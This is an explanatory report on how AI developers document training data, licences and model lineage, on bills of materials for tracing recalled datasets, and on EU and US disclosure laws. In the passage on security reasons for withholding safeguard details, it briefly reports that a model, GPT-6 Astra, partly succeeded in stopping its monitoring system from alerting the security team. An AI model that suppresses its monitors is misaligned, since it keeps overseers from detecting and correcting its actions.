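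The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies on 100 items, each worth a point, and draws partly on information that the companies supply. Mamirov and colleagues see this as a weakness, because regulators and customers can usually work only with what is already public. However, requesting information from companies allows for more exact questions. In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* includes a request for the five largest sources of usage data, meaning data from people's use of Google's products, that went into the model. Google's answer began with a general description of its pre-training dataset and scored zero. On web crawling, Google answered that publishers can use a control called Google-Extended to decide whether Google may train future Gemini models on their sites.

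The companies in that edition averaged 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the weakest areas. Some questions had changed, so the fall is not entirely due to companies disclosing less. xAI, one of the leaders in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored 14. The two projects reward different things, and a high score in the Atlas is poor evidence that a company has described its data.

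### Reasons for withholding information

Competition best explains the gaps in what developers disclose about training data. Mamirov and colleagues point out that detailed documents can reveal a company's data sources, training methods or architecture to its rivals. Intercom gave a similar reason for not naming Fin's base model. The argument is fairly strong for withholding an exact recipe, such as the share of each source in the training data. It is much weaker for withholding the languages covered, the collection dates or the rules on consent, which would help a customer far more than a competitor. Google also shows that a large developer can name its base models without obvious damage, although this is easier when the models are its own.

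Security is a better reason for withholding details of safeguards. OpenAI publishes a summary of an internal Safeguards Report but withholds details that might help attackers, a risk Procope and colleagues warned of. OpenAI's leaders relied on the full report when they decided that the safeguards for dots were sufficient, so outsiders can't properly check that decision. An independent auditor could read the full report without making it public. Security doesn't justify withholding everything about safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had some success at keeping its monitoring system from paging the security team, which warns customers of a weakness without explaining how to exploit it.

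Lawsuits are another plausible concern. A list of the books or websites in the training data could help their owners sue, as could a frank answer about consent. For the owners, this is a reason for disclosure, because they can't defend their rights if they don't know that a company used their material. Disclosing only broad categories is a compromise that gives litigants less information, but it also gives the dataset's critics and the model's users very little.

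Ordinary organisational problems probably explain some of the rest. Mamirov and colleagues note that documentation takes time, and that the engineers, safety researchers and communications staff who have the information often work separately. The same writers also have to divide their time among model cards, datasheets and system cards. A shared format would help with these problems more than with secrecy.

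### Unpublished and unrecorded information

A company may have tested a model even if it hasn't published the documentation. In the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that Google said it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google still hadn't published the card a week after first saying this. If Google's account is correct, it had test results to support its decision to release the model, but developers deciding that week whether to build on the model couldn't see them.

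According to its 2026 report on responsible AI, Google also has internal launch reviews for both models and the applications built with them. It presumably knows more about how its products combine models than anyone could learn from single-model cards. The same is likely true of OpenAI, whose Safeguards Report is fuller than its public summary.

When a developer leaves a gap in its public documentation, it may not have a good internal record either. The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild had "Unknown" where nobody could recover the facts, and a company that gathered web pages for years may also be unable to recover them. In their index, Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist, and "Not applicable" when a field was irrelevant. Developers could add similar labels to their own cards,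 including one for "tested but not published". The shop would then know whether to ask its supplier for a safety test under a confidentiality agreement or to run one itself.

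## How information is lost when models are built on other models

A supplier may want to answer the shop's questions but lack the information. It did not make the base model behind the assistant's small language model, and the base model's developer did not make all of the training data. At each handover, someone writes a new document and decides how much of the old one to copy.

### One warning and one licence term

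Suppose the base model's training data includes a collection of forum posts about shopping. The collection's datasheet warns that almost all the posters live in the United States, so their posts about refunds reflect American law. The collection's licence allows only non-commercial use.

The base model's developer names the collection in a model card but leaves out the warning and the licence term. The supplier then trains the base model further on the shop's chats. The card for the resulting small model lists the base model and the chats, but the document for the whole assistant lists only "small model 4.0".

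The shop's AI assistant tells a customer in Leeds that her refund depends on which state she lives in. To find the warning about this problem, the shop's manager would have to go from the assistant's document to the small model's card, then to the base model's card, and finally to the dataset's datasheet. The shop is also making money from a product built partly on data released for non-commercial use. Every document is accurate, but the base model's card omitted both the warning and the non-commercial restriction, and nobody further downstream had a reason to look for them.

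Developers can't solve this by copying everything forward, because nobody would read a card that repeated every warning from every item behind a model. In *Model Maps* (2026), Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues traced by hand the datasets, models, websites and tests behind 15 families of language models. For OLMo 3, an unusually open family from the research institute Ai2, they recorded 681 items and 1,357 links between them.

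The OLMo 3 map also contains an example of a licence problem several steps upstream. The developers avoided building directly on Meta's Llama models because of their licence terms, but they used prompts from a dataset called OpenThoughts3. That dataset includes prompts from another dataset, Big-Math, which Llama 3.1 had rewritten. Hong and colleagues describe this only as a potential violation, but it shows that avoiding Llama among the immediate sources was not enough to rule out a licence problem.

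### Model cards across two million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared related models across all 1.86 million then public on Hugging Face. A developer who uploads a derived model can add a tag that identifies its parent and the method used to make it, such as further training or compression. The researchers downloaded these tags, used them to link parents and children into family trees, and then fetched each model's card. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 models in five generations. A derived model without a tag appears to have no parent, so the real families are probably larger.

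When a parent model and its child both had a model card, the child's card was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, roughly half the length of the parent's. That is about 600 words at the average word length in these cards.

About 30% of derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These were all models made by further training, including training that produces a small add-on file called an adapter, and not merged or compressed models. Laufer and colleagues therefore suspect that common training software writes these cards. Such software can record the training settings and the final score, but it has no information about whether the model is fit to advise customers on refunds.

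Neither card length nor the phrase count measures how many warnings disappeared. Length is a crude measure of lost information because much of a parent model's card may be installation instructions and test results, which a child model's card can sensibly replace with a link. The phrase count probably also misses some automatic cards, because a card written by a language model need not contain either phrase.

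The changes in licence are stronger evidence, because a developer may have good reasons to write a shorter card, but not to drop a term that the parent's licence requires them to pass on. In about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the two models had different licences, and the changes tended to be from companies' restrictive licences to looser ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. But when a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, which don't have those restrictions on use.

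### Two audits of licences

Two audits from 2026 traced licences from datasets through models to applications. Both started with Hugging Face models that declare their training datasets, then searched GitHub, a software-sharing site, for applications whose code loads those models.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covers three permissive licences: MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause. These allow almost any reuse, as long as whoever redistributes the work includes the licence text and the copyright notice, which names the owner. The researchers counted a dataset or model as compliant if its files contained at least 90% of the licence text and at least one copyright notice. Among those with a permissive label, only 23 of 1,015 datasets (2.3%) and 132 of 4,077 models (3.2%) were compliant. Most of the others had only the label, so people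 who reused them had no copyright notice to pass on.

For the few that passed, software searched the downstream files for the upstream copyright notice, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The notice survived in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (27.59%), and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (5.75%). If the two steps are independent, the share of chains that keep the required notice at both is:

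$$\frac{16}{58} \times \frac{121}{2104} \approx 0.2759 \times 0.0575 \approx 0.016 = 1.6\%$$

Of 1,000 chains that start with complete notices, about 276 would keep the dataset's notice at the first step, and about 16 of those would also keep the model's notice at the second.

Independence means that developers who use a model are no more likely to keep its notice if the model's developer kept the dataset's. This is doubtful, because careful developers may prefer to build on the work of other careful developers. The audit's data also casts doubt on it. Jewitt and colleagues found 27 applications with both a compliant dataset and a compliant model upstream, and 12 of them (44%) kept both notices, where a rate of 1.6% would give fewer than one. The sample was small, and the test was slightly different because it looked for both notices in the application's own files, but the gap is very large.

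The first sample is also small, at 58 links, so the true rate at the first step could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%, and the product from 1.0% to 2.3%. Even this range is too narrow, because the 58 links start from at most 23 datasets, and one popular dataset could account for many of them. The 1.6% is best treated as an illustration of how quickly losses compound.

In their second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same five researchers instead sorted licences into seven categories and checked whether the category changed along the chain. The categories included sharealike licences, which require derived works to carry the same terms, and machine-learning licences, which prohibit certain uses, such as surveillance. The "Unknown" category covered missing and unclear licences.

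Of 232,270 chains, 87,639 had a known licence category for the dataset, the model and the application. In 32,901 of these (37.5%), at least one category disappeared. In the first audit, notices disappeared more often between model and application, but licence categories disappeared more often between dataset and model. Of the 87,639 chains, 23.9% lost a category only between dataset and model, 5.5% only between model and application, and 8.1% at both steps.

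The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which developers often use for document search, has an Apache-2.0 licence label, and 1,656 applications use it. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three have sharealike terms, but the model's label shows neither fact. The restrictions on StarCoder, a model that writes code, mostly disappeared in the applications that used it. Of the 321 applications with a known licence, 314 no longer had one in the machine-learning category.

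Permissive licences were kept from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.7% for sharealike ones. But developers often put a permissive licence on their own work anyway, so the dataset's and application's licences would often match even if nobody had checked.

Jewitt and colleagues tracked licence labels, not legal status, and it is still unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, so the 37.5% doesn't mean that more than a third of these chains are illegal. Popular datasets are also counted many times, since Wikipedia alone starts 4,849 chains. Both audits leave out the roughly 93% of Hugging Face models that don't declare their training data, and the developers of those models may handle licences better or worse.

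Licence notices are a useful test case for other documentation because their text is fixed and developers have a legal reason to keep them. If these notices often get lost, a warning about American refund law, which nobody has to pass on, could easily be lost more often. But developers may skip a copyright line as boilerplate and still pass on a warning that affects their product. They would probably put it in their own words, which a text search like the first audit's would miss. If an application loads a model by name, readers can also use the name to find the model's page, even if the developers copied nothing from it. Neither audit tracked warnings, so the share that survives is unknown.

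### Training data written by other models

Provenance can also be lost inside a dataset, when one model has produced or selected another model's training data. Hong and colleagues distinguish four ways a model can do this: it can write the data, label it, discard examples it scores as poor, or remove examples it classifies as unsafe.

In the shop, the result can be a loop. Suppose the large language model quotes the old returns deadline to some customers. The shop saves the chats, and the supplier trains the small model on them. The small model then gives the old deadline to more customers, and the supplier uses those chats to train the next small model. By then the mistake appears in thousands of chats and looks well supported, even though the policy page has had the correct deadline all along. Intercom has a similar arrangement, training Fin's models on logs that include Fin's own earlier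 replies.

A model that labels data can cause a similar loop. Suppose it labels the review "Great, another broken blender" as praise. A complaints detector trained on its labels will tend to miss sarcastic complaints. If a shop then saves only the complaints the detector finds, the next training set will contain even fewer sarcastic ones.

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model on another model's output, as Ai2 did when it trained OLMo 3 partly on text from its predecessor, OLMo 2. It can also happen unintentionally. According to Hong and colleagues, Anthropic noticed that an early version of Claude 4 was repeating falsehoods generated by Claude 3, and found that the company had accidentally collected Claude 3's output from the web. Testing can also be circular. Google evaluated Gemini 2.5 on two benchmarks that use Gemini 2.5 as the judge, and the model may favour its own answers.

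Repeated training on a model's own output can make each generation worse, an effect that researchers call model collapse. But generated data is cheap, and it can supply examples that are scarce in real conversations. A developer can weigh this risk against these benefits only if the datasheet shows that a model was involved. The table lists the questions that could reveal a model's involvement and explains how a true answer could still hide it.

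| What the model did | Datasheet question that could reveal it | True answer that would hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the replies | How the creators acquired the data | "We saved customer-service conversations" |
| Labelled the chats | What labelling they did, and with what software | "We marked each chat as a complaint or a question" |
| Discarded some chats | What cleaning they did | "We removed low-quality chats" |
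| Wrote web pages that the creators later collected | How the creators acquired the data | "We collected public web pages" |

Adding a question about the name and version of any model involved would fix the problems in the first three rows. It would help little with the last row, because a dataset's creators may not know which web pages a model wrote. For example, Anthropic discovered Claude 3's text only after the new model had started to repeat it.

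Even a perfect datasheet covers only one dataset. The datasheet for this year's chats might list small model 4.0 as the source of some replies. A reader would still need to find out that this model was trained on last year's chats, and that the large model wrote the replies in those. This requires a record of how the datasets and models are connected.

### How bills of materials record the links

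Software companies already use bills of materials to find out which of their products contain a faulty package. Two bill-of-materials formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation project. Version 3.0.1 of its specification, SPDX (2024), includes AI models and datasets alongside ordinary software. CycloneDX version 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

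An SPDX record consists of items and named links between them. Each link reads like a short sentence, such as "small model 4.0 trainedOn shop chats". SPDX's *RelationshipType* list also includes `testedOn`, `dependsOn`, `descendantOf` and `generates`. A developer can use `generates` to record that a model produced a dataset.

SPDX's *AI* profile requires exactly one declared and one concluded licence for each AI package, and its *Dataset* profile requires the same for each dataset. The declared licence is the one found in the package itself, and the concluded licence is the one the record's writer believes applies. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the writer could declare Apache-2.0 and conclude something more cautious after looking at the 21 datasets. The record would still be valid if the writer entered Apache-2.0 for both without looking at them.

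CycloneDX puts much of the same information inside the entry for each model. The example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* is a text-to-speech model. Its entry names a base model as an ancestor and links to the base model's card and bill of materials, so a reader can continue upstream. The entry also contains a short model card with fields for limitations and ethical concerns, where a developer could repeat an upstream warning. The training dataset has a separate entry, but that entry gives the version only as "SNAPSHOT". If the dataset's creators later withdrew a version, a reader could not tell from this record whether the model was trained on it.

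CycloneDX has a separate type of entry for external services, such as a model that the shop's supplier reaches through an API. The entry covers the service's address, how users log in and what kinds of data flow in each direction. The supplier could record that customers' messages leave its own systems, which is useful for privacy, even if it knows nothing about how the other company trained the model.

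A small dependency graph for the shop's assistant, with SPDX's names for the links, could look like this:

```text
shop assistant
|-- dependsOn --> safety classifier 3.1
|                 `-- trainedOn --> forum posts
|-- dependsOn --> search model 2.0
|                 `-- trainedOn --> (not stated)
|-- dependsOn --> router 5.2
|                 `-- trainedOn --> shop chats
|-- dependsOn --> small model 4.0
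|                 |-- trainedOn --> shop chats
|                 `-- descendantOf --> base model 1.0
|                                      `-- trainedOn --> forum posts
`-- dependsOn --> large model 2.0
                  |-- generates --> shop chats
                  `-- trainedOn --> (not stated)
```

The forum posts reach the assistant through both the safety classifier and the small model's base model. The large model influences customers even when the router doesn't choose it, because the small model and the router were both trained on chats that contain its replies. A list of the five models would show neither fact. Each dataset in the graph could also have a Croissant record or a datasheet with the details.

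### Tracing a recalled dataset

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), developers had built many other image generators from it, and nobody could list them all.

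With a complete graph, such a list would be easy to produce. Suppose the creators of the forum collection withdraw it because it contains private messages that the writers never agreed to publish. The supplier could trace it as follows:

1. Establish which versions of the collection contain the messages.
2. Find every model with a `trainedOn` link to one of those versions. These are the safety classifier and the base model.
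3. Find every model descended from those. This adds the small model.
4. Check whether any affected model has generated a dataset, and if so, repeat the search from there. In this graph, none has.
5. Find every system that depends on an affected model, which leads to the shop's assistant.

The supplier then has to decide what to do about each model. Deleting the forum posts does not remove their influence from a model that has learned from them. The classifier may be harmless, since it only blocks or flags text, but the small model might repeat a private message to a customer. The supplier could test the small model for this, retrain it from a different base model, or send all questions to the large model in the meantime. The graph identifies the models to examine but doesn't show how badly the recalled data affected them.

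Other papers describe much the same procedure. *Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science* (2025) gives the example of a climate dataset that its publishers retract because of an error, after which a provenance system flags every result derived from it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) starts from a list of 16,977 models flagged for security threats. It uses Hugging Face tags to find the models' descendants and searches code to find applications that use them.

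The method fails when an upstream link is missing, because the search misses everything below the gap and the resulting list still looks complete. Suppose the base model's developer had written only "public web data". The second step would then find only the safety classifier. The link from the small model to its base model would still be correct, but the search would never reach it. The supplier might replace the classifier and tell the shop that the recall was complete, while the small model could still repeat the private messages.

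The large model is a harder case because its developer has not disclosed the training data. If that data included the forum posts, the replies the model wrote for the shop's chats are suspect, and so is the router trained on them, but the supplier has no way to check. Hong and colleagues stopped tracing whenever they reached an API, partly because companies often disclose little about what is behind one. Their map for GPT-4 has 38 items, compared with 681 for OLMo 3. A reader who didn't know how little OpenAI had disclosed might conclude that GPT-4 was the simpler model.

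SPDX partly addresses this problem with a field on each link for recording how complete the information is. A draft ISO/IEC standard for SPDX also has separate entries for "none" and "no assertion", much as a datasheet can distinguish "No" from "Unknown". With this information, the supplier could treat the large model as possibly affected instead of assuming it was safe. But the completeness field is optional, and a developer who leaves out the training data may well leave this out too.

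Such gaps are common. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every record contained the fields that the format requires, so a validity check would have found no problems, but only 39.35% listed a dataset and 16.74% listed technical limitations. Nearly all had a description, but it was more than placeholder text in only 211 records (0.22%).

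Some of these gaps may come from the software. No record listed an intended use, a standard part of a model card, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's rules may have affected which fields it filled in. A missing dataset also matters less for a derived model if the base model's record lists one. Even so, the large number of empty dataset fields suggests that a recall would miss many models.

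Jewitt and colleagues argue in their second audit that SPDX and CycloneDX can represent a full chain. The generator that Erfan and colleagues used fills in CycloneDX records automatically, so the audit's further claim that no tool does this for either format is too strong. However, the generator can only use what developers have already published, so better software would help collect scattered information but not information that developers keep secret.

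*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that undocumented base models and records scattered across several sites are the most serious barriers to tracing a language model's origins, both for people who publish models and for those who reuse them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes reconstructing missing links between related models from their tags and configuration files, which describe how a model is set up.

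This could identify the small model's base model if the supplier had forgotten to record it. It probably couldn't show that the base model was trained on the forum posts, because two models with the same configuration can have completely different training data. The supplier would have to get that information from the base model's developer, who may have little reason to provide it unless required to by contract or law.

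## What the law requires developers to document

The developer of a base model may have little commercial reason to tell a company building on the model about its training data. In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers to share some of this information since August 2025, but the EU has postponed its most detailed requirement, a technical file on how a whole system works, until at least December 2027. California has required public summaries of training data since January 2026, and other American rules cover automated decisions and health software.

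### Europe's technical file

Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system must write a technical file. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include some that are part of products such as medical devices, and some standalone systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. The shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk, but it could become so if its supplier adapted it to screen job applicants.

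The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the file's minimum contents. The supplier would have to explain how the software components "build on or feed into each other" and how it used or modified any pre-trained systems from other companies. It would also need dated and signed test reports, accuracy figures for the groups of people the system is meant for, and a record of changes. These requirements cover much of what a good system document needs, but they do not specifically include results with the safeguards on and off.

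Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" for the documentation of training data. Providers describe the data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how they obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. This matches the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" on composition, collection and preprocessing. Annex IV has no explicit equivalent of the paper's questions about funding, consent or who will correct errors.

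National authorities can read the file, and so can notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some systems before they go on sale. An applicant whom the system rejects has no general right to see the file. Few standalone systems will have an outside check before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists the types of system that notified bodies can apply to assess, and the only standalone uses on the list are biometric ones such as emotion recognition. The supplier would therefore assess its own recruitment system, and an authority might not open the file until somebody complained.

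The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the technical file requirement to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products. The EU delayed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier could release its recruitment system in November 2027 and sell it for years without a technical file, as long as it made no significant design changes. This gives companies a reason to release early and avoid major improvements. If public authorities are the intended users, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

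### Information for companies that build on a model

Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, already have separate duties. *Article 53* requires them to keep technical documentation for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They must also give information about the model to companies that intend to build it into their own systems.

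The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what companies that integrate a model should receive from its developer. The list includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type and provenance of the training data. Developers must also describe how they curated that data. According to the Commission's *Recital 101*, companies need a good understanding of a model to integrate it and to meet their own legal obligations.

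The shop's supplier could therefore ask the large model's developer where the training data came from. It might learn only that the data included public web pages and licensed books, because Annex XII doesn't specify how detailed the answer has to be, and developers may protect trade secrets. Article 53 gives the shop itself no right to this information, because it buys a finished assistant rather than building one. The same is true of businesses that buy Fin, while Intercom can request documents from the developers of the models it uses.

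Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk under the Act. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information on the architecture and use, but they don't have to publish the datasets. If the small model's base model is open source, the supplier can inspect its weights but may have less right to information about its data than it would for a commercial model.

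For high-risk systems, Article 25 will also require a provider and the companies that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The agreement binds only the provider and its direct supplier, so a contract with the classifier's developer places no duty on the people who collected its forum posts.

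A company that turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one becomes the new provider. The original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will probably add this condition to their terms. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines, but postponed both the duties and the technical file requirement.

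### The public summary of training content

Article 53 also requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a mandatory template with sections on the model, its data sources and data processing. Developers must list large public datasets, describe private ones, and state whether they trained on data from their own users. For material collected from the web, they must give the crawlers' names, the collection period and the top 10% of domains. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

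A large developer that collected pages from a million domains would list 100,000 of them. The owner of a small blog would probably not find it on the list, and could not tell from this whether the developer had collected the blog's pages.

The template fills one of the datasheet's gaps, because it has fields for the general-purpose models that generated synthetic training data. However, it has no section for limitations, so a developer who trained on the forum posts might have to name the collection but could leave out the warning that it reflects American refund law.

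A company that becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model by changing an existing one only has to describe the data it added and refer to the original model's summary. This saves work, but it depends on the original developer having published a summary.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. If they cannot recover some facts about an older model, they must state and justify the gaps. If they train a model on more data, they must update its summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

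### Early compliance in Europe

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026) searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and four from other developers. They also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not have the official title.

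The researchers split the template into 242 checks and scored each applicable one as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), giving more weight to important questions. One set of checks measured transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct), and the other measured usefulness (whether people could easily find and understand it).

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
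|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Blankvoort and colleagues say they calculated the overall scores by averaging the section scores, but the overall scores don't match those averages. Averaging the section scores gives SmolLM3 about 70% for usefulness and Bielik about 83%, which reverses their order. Apertus still ranks first and Phi-4 last on both measures.

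The gap between them comes partly from answers like one in the Phi-4 document. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The Apertus developers filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply. Bria AI had an easier task because it trained only on licensed data, so most of the questions about web data did not apply.

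Bielik shows how summaries can leave gaps when one model is built on another. Its developers describe it as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, but the researchers found no summary from Mistral. Mistral may not have been late, since a summary for an older model is not due until August 2027. Without that summary, readers can learn what data SpeakLeash added but not what data the Mistral model was trained on.

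These results predate enforcement, and five documents are too few to show how companies in general comply. Google has since published a summary for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The scores also depend on one evaluator's judgement, which a second person checked. Because they are based on published documents, a company could leave out an embarrassing dataset and still score well.

### California's training-data law

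California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must address twelve topics, according to a court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include the sources and size of the data, when developers collected it, how they processed it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material (Shen, Liu and colleagues, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026). Developers must also describe their use of synthetic data.

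The documentation that AB 2013 requires is closer to a datasheet than what European rules require of model developers, and it is public. But Shen and colleagues list several facts that AB 2013 does not require, such as whether people consented, which vendors supplied the data and how much the people who labelled it earned. A datasheet has questions on consent and pay.

The law applies to many more companies than the largest AI developers. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a company can come under it by retraining or fine-tuning a model, if this materially changes how the system works. The law also covers systems released or substantially modified since January 2022, so some developers have had to reconstruct old records. The few exemptions include systems whose sole purpose is security and systems that only federal agencies use for defence (Goodwin, 2026).

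The law's main weakness is its vagueness. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law does not define "high-level", has no compliance mechanism and does not address trade secrets. Perkins Coie, another law firm, cites a legislative analysis that expected the law to be enforced through California's general unfair competition law. No agency has to check the summaries before developers publish them.

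OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted disclosures. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), these describe the training data broadly, without details about individual datasets. Such broad descriptions may well satisfy the law, but a dataset's creators could not use them to find out whether a company had trained on their work.

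xAI sued instead. In December 2025, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to the privacy association IAPP (2026). These protect free speech, private property and due process, among other rights.

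On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not rule that the law was constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker (2026) stresses. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July, CAIDP still expected the court's opinion later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

### Colorado and American health software

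Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it on 14 May 2026. The new law covers software that materially influences decisions about people's education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), from 1 January 2027 developers must tell the companies that use such software about its intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and give them instructions for human review. They must also report important updates and keep records for at least three years. xAI has challenged Colorado's law too, and the case could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

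A datasheet would provide much more than "categories of training data." A developer could write "past job applications" without giving their dates or the groups they covered. If the software helped to reject an applicant, the applicant would get a plain description of the software's role within 30 days, but not the developer's documentation. The attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must give companies 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action.

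The federal rule for health software, HTI-1, is more specific. It applies to developers of certified health software that includes predictive tools, such as one that estimates which patients are likely to return to hospital. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the required information, including the tool's funding source, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had to provide it by the end of 2024, in plain language, on the screen or through a link. So a doctor can check which uses are unsuitable while working with the tool, which neither Europe's technical file nor California's summaries make easy.

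In December 2025, the federal office for health technology (ASTP/ONC) proposed withdrawing this requirement in a rule called HTI-5, and it took comments until 27 February 2026 (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025). The rule would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" what the office calls the AI model card requirements. ASTP/ONC expects the changes to reduce costs for developers and health care providers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, two further reasons are a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The office still described HTI-5 as a proposal in August 2026.

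### Standards and codes of practice

Annex IV requires providers to describe the provenance of their data, but doesn't specify how far back to go or how much detail to give. European standards are supposed to supply these details. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that postponing the high-risk rules gives the standards committee time to publish the standards. Meanwhile, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has issued a guide to structuring and keeping the technical file.

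Developers of general-purpose models can already rely on a voluntary code. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits its signatories to keeping model documentation up to date for regulators and downstream companies. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the documentation duties another way.

The United States has no equivalent. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats dataset documentation as a key part of managing AI risks, but that no federal guidelines specify a format and nobody oversees compliance. NIST has also been working on a draft standard for documenting datasets and models. The standard would be voluntary, but if courts or large customers adopted it, it could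 help settle what a phrase such as "high-level summary" means.

The table compares the main duties.

| Duty | What developers disclose about data | Who can read it | Who checks it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file | Provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning | Authorities and notified bodies | Mostly the provider, then authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU information for builders | Type, provenance and curation | Companies that build on the model | AI Office | Since August 2025 |
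| EU public summary | Sources, web domains, user data and synthetic data | Everyone | AI Office | Since August 2025 for new models |
| California's AB 2013 | Twelve topics in a general summary | Everyone | Probably courts, under unfair competition law | Since January 2026 |
| Colorado's law | Categories of training data | Companies that use the software | Attorney general | January 2027 |
| US health-software rule | Descriptions of training and test data | Users of the software | Federal certification programme | Since the end of 2024, withdrawal proposed |

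### Who must document the shop's assistant

Suppose the shop also sells to customers in Ireland and California. The large model's developer has the most to write. It must keep documentation for European regulators, inform the supplier, and publish both a European and a Californian summary. If the small model's base model is open source, the base model's developer may have to publish only the two summaries.

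The supplier trained the small model on the shop's chats. If this materially changed how the model works, California requires the supplier to publish a summary of the training data. The EU requires one only if the change is large enough, under the Commission's guidelines, to make the supplier a model provider.

The supplier might have no legal duty to document the data behind the search model, router and safety classifier, which are three of the five models. They are too specialised to count as general-purpose models, and California's law may not cover them because they do not generate text for customers.

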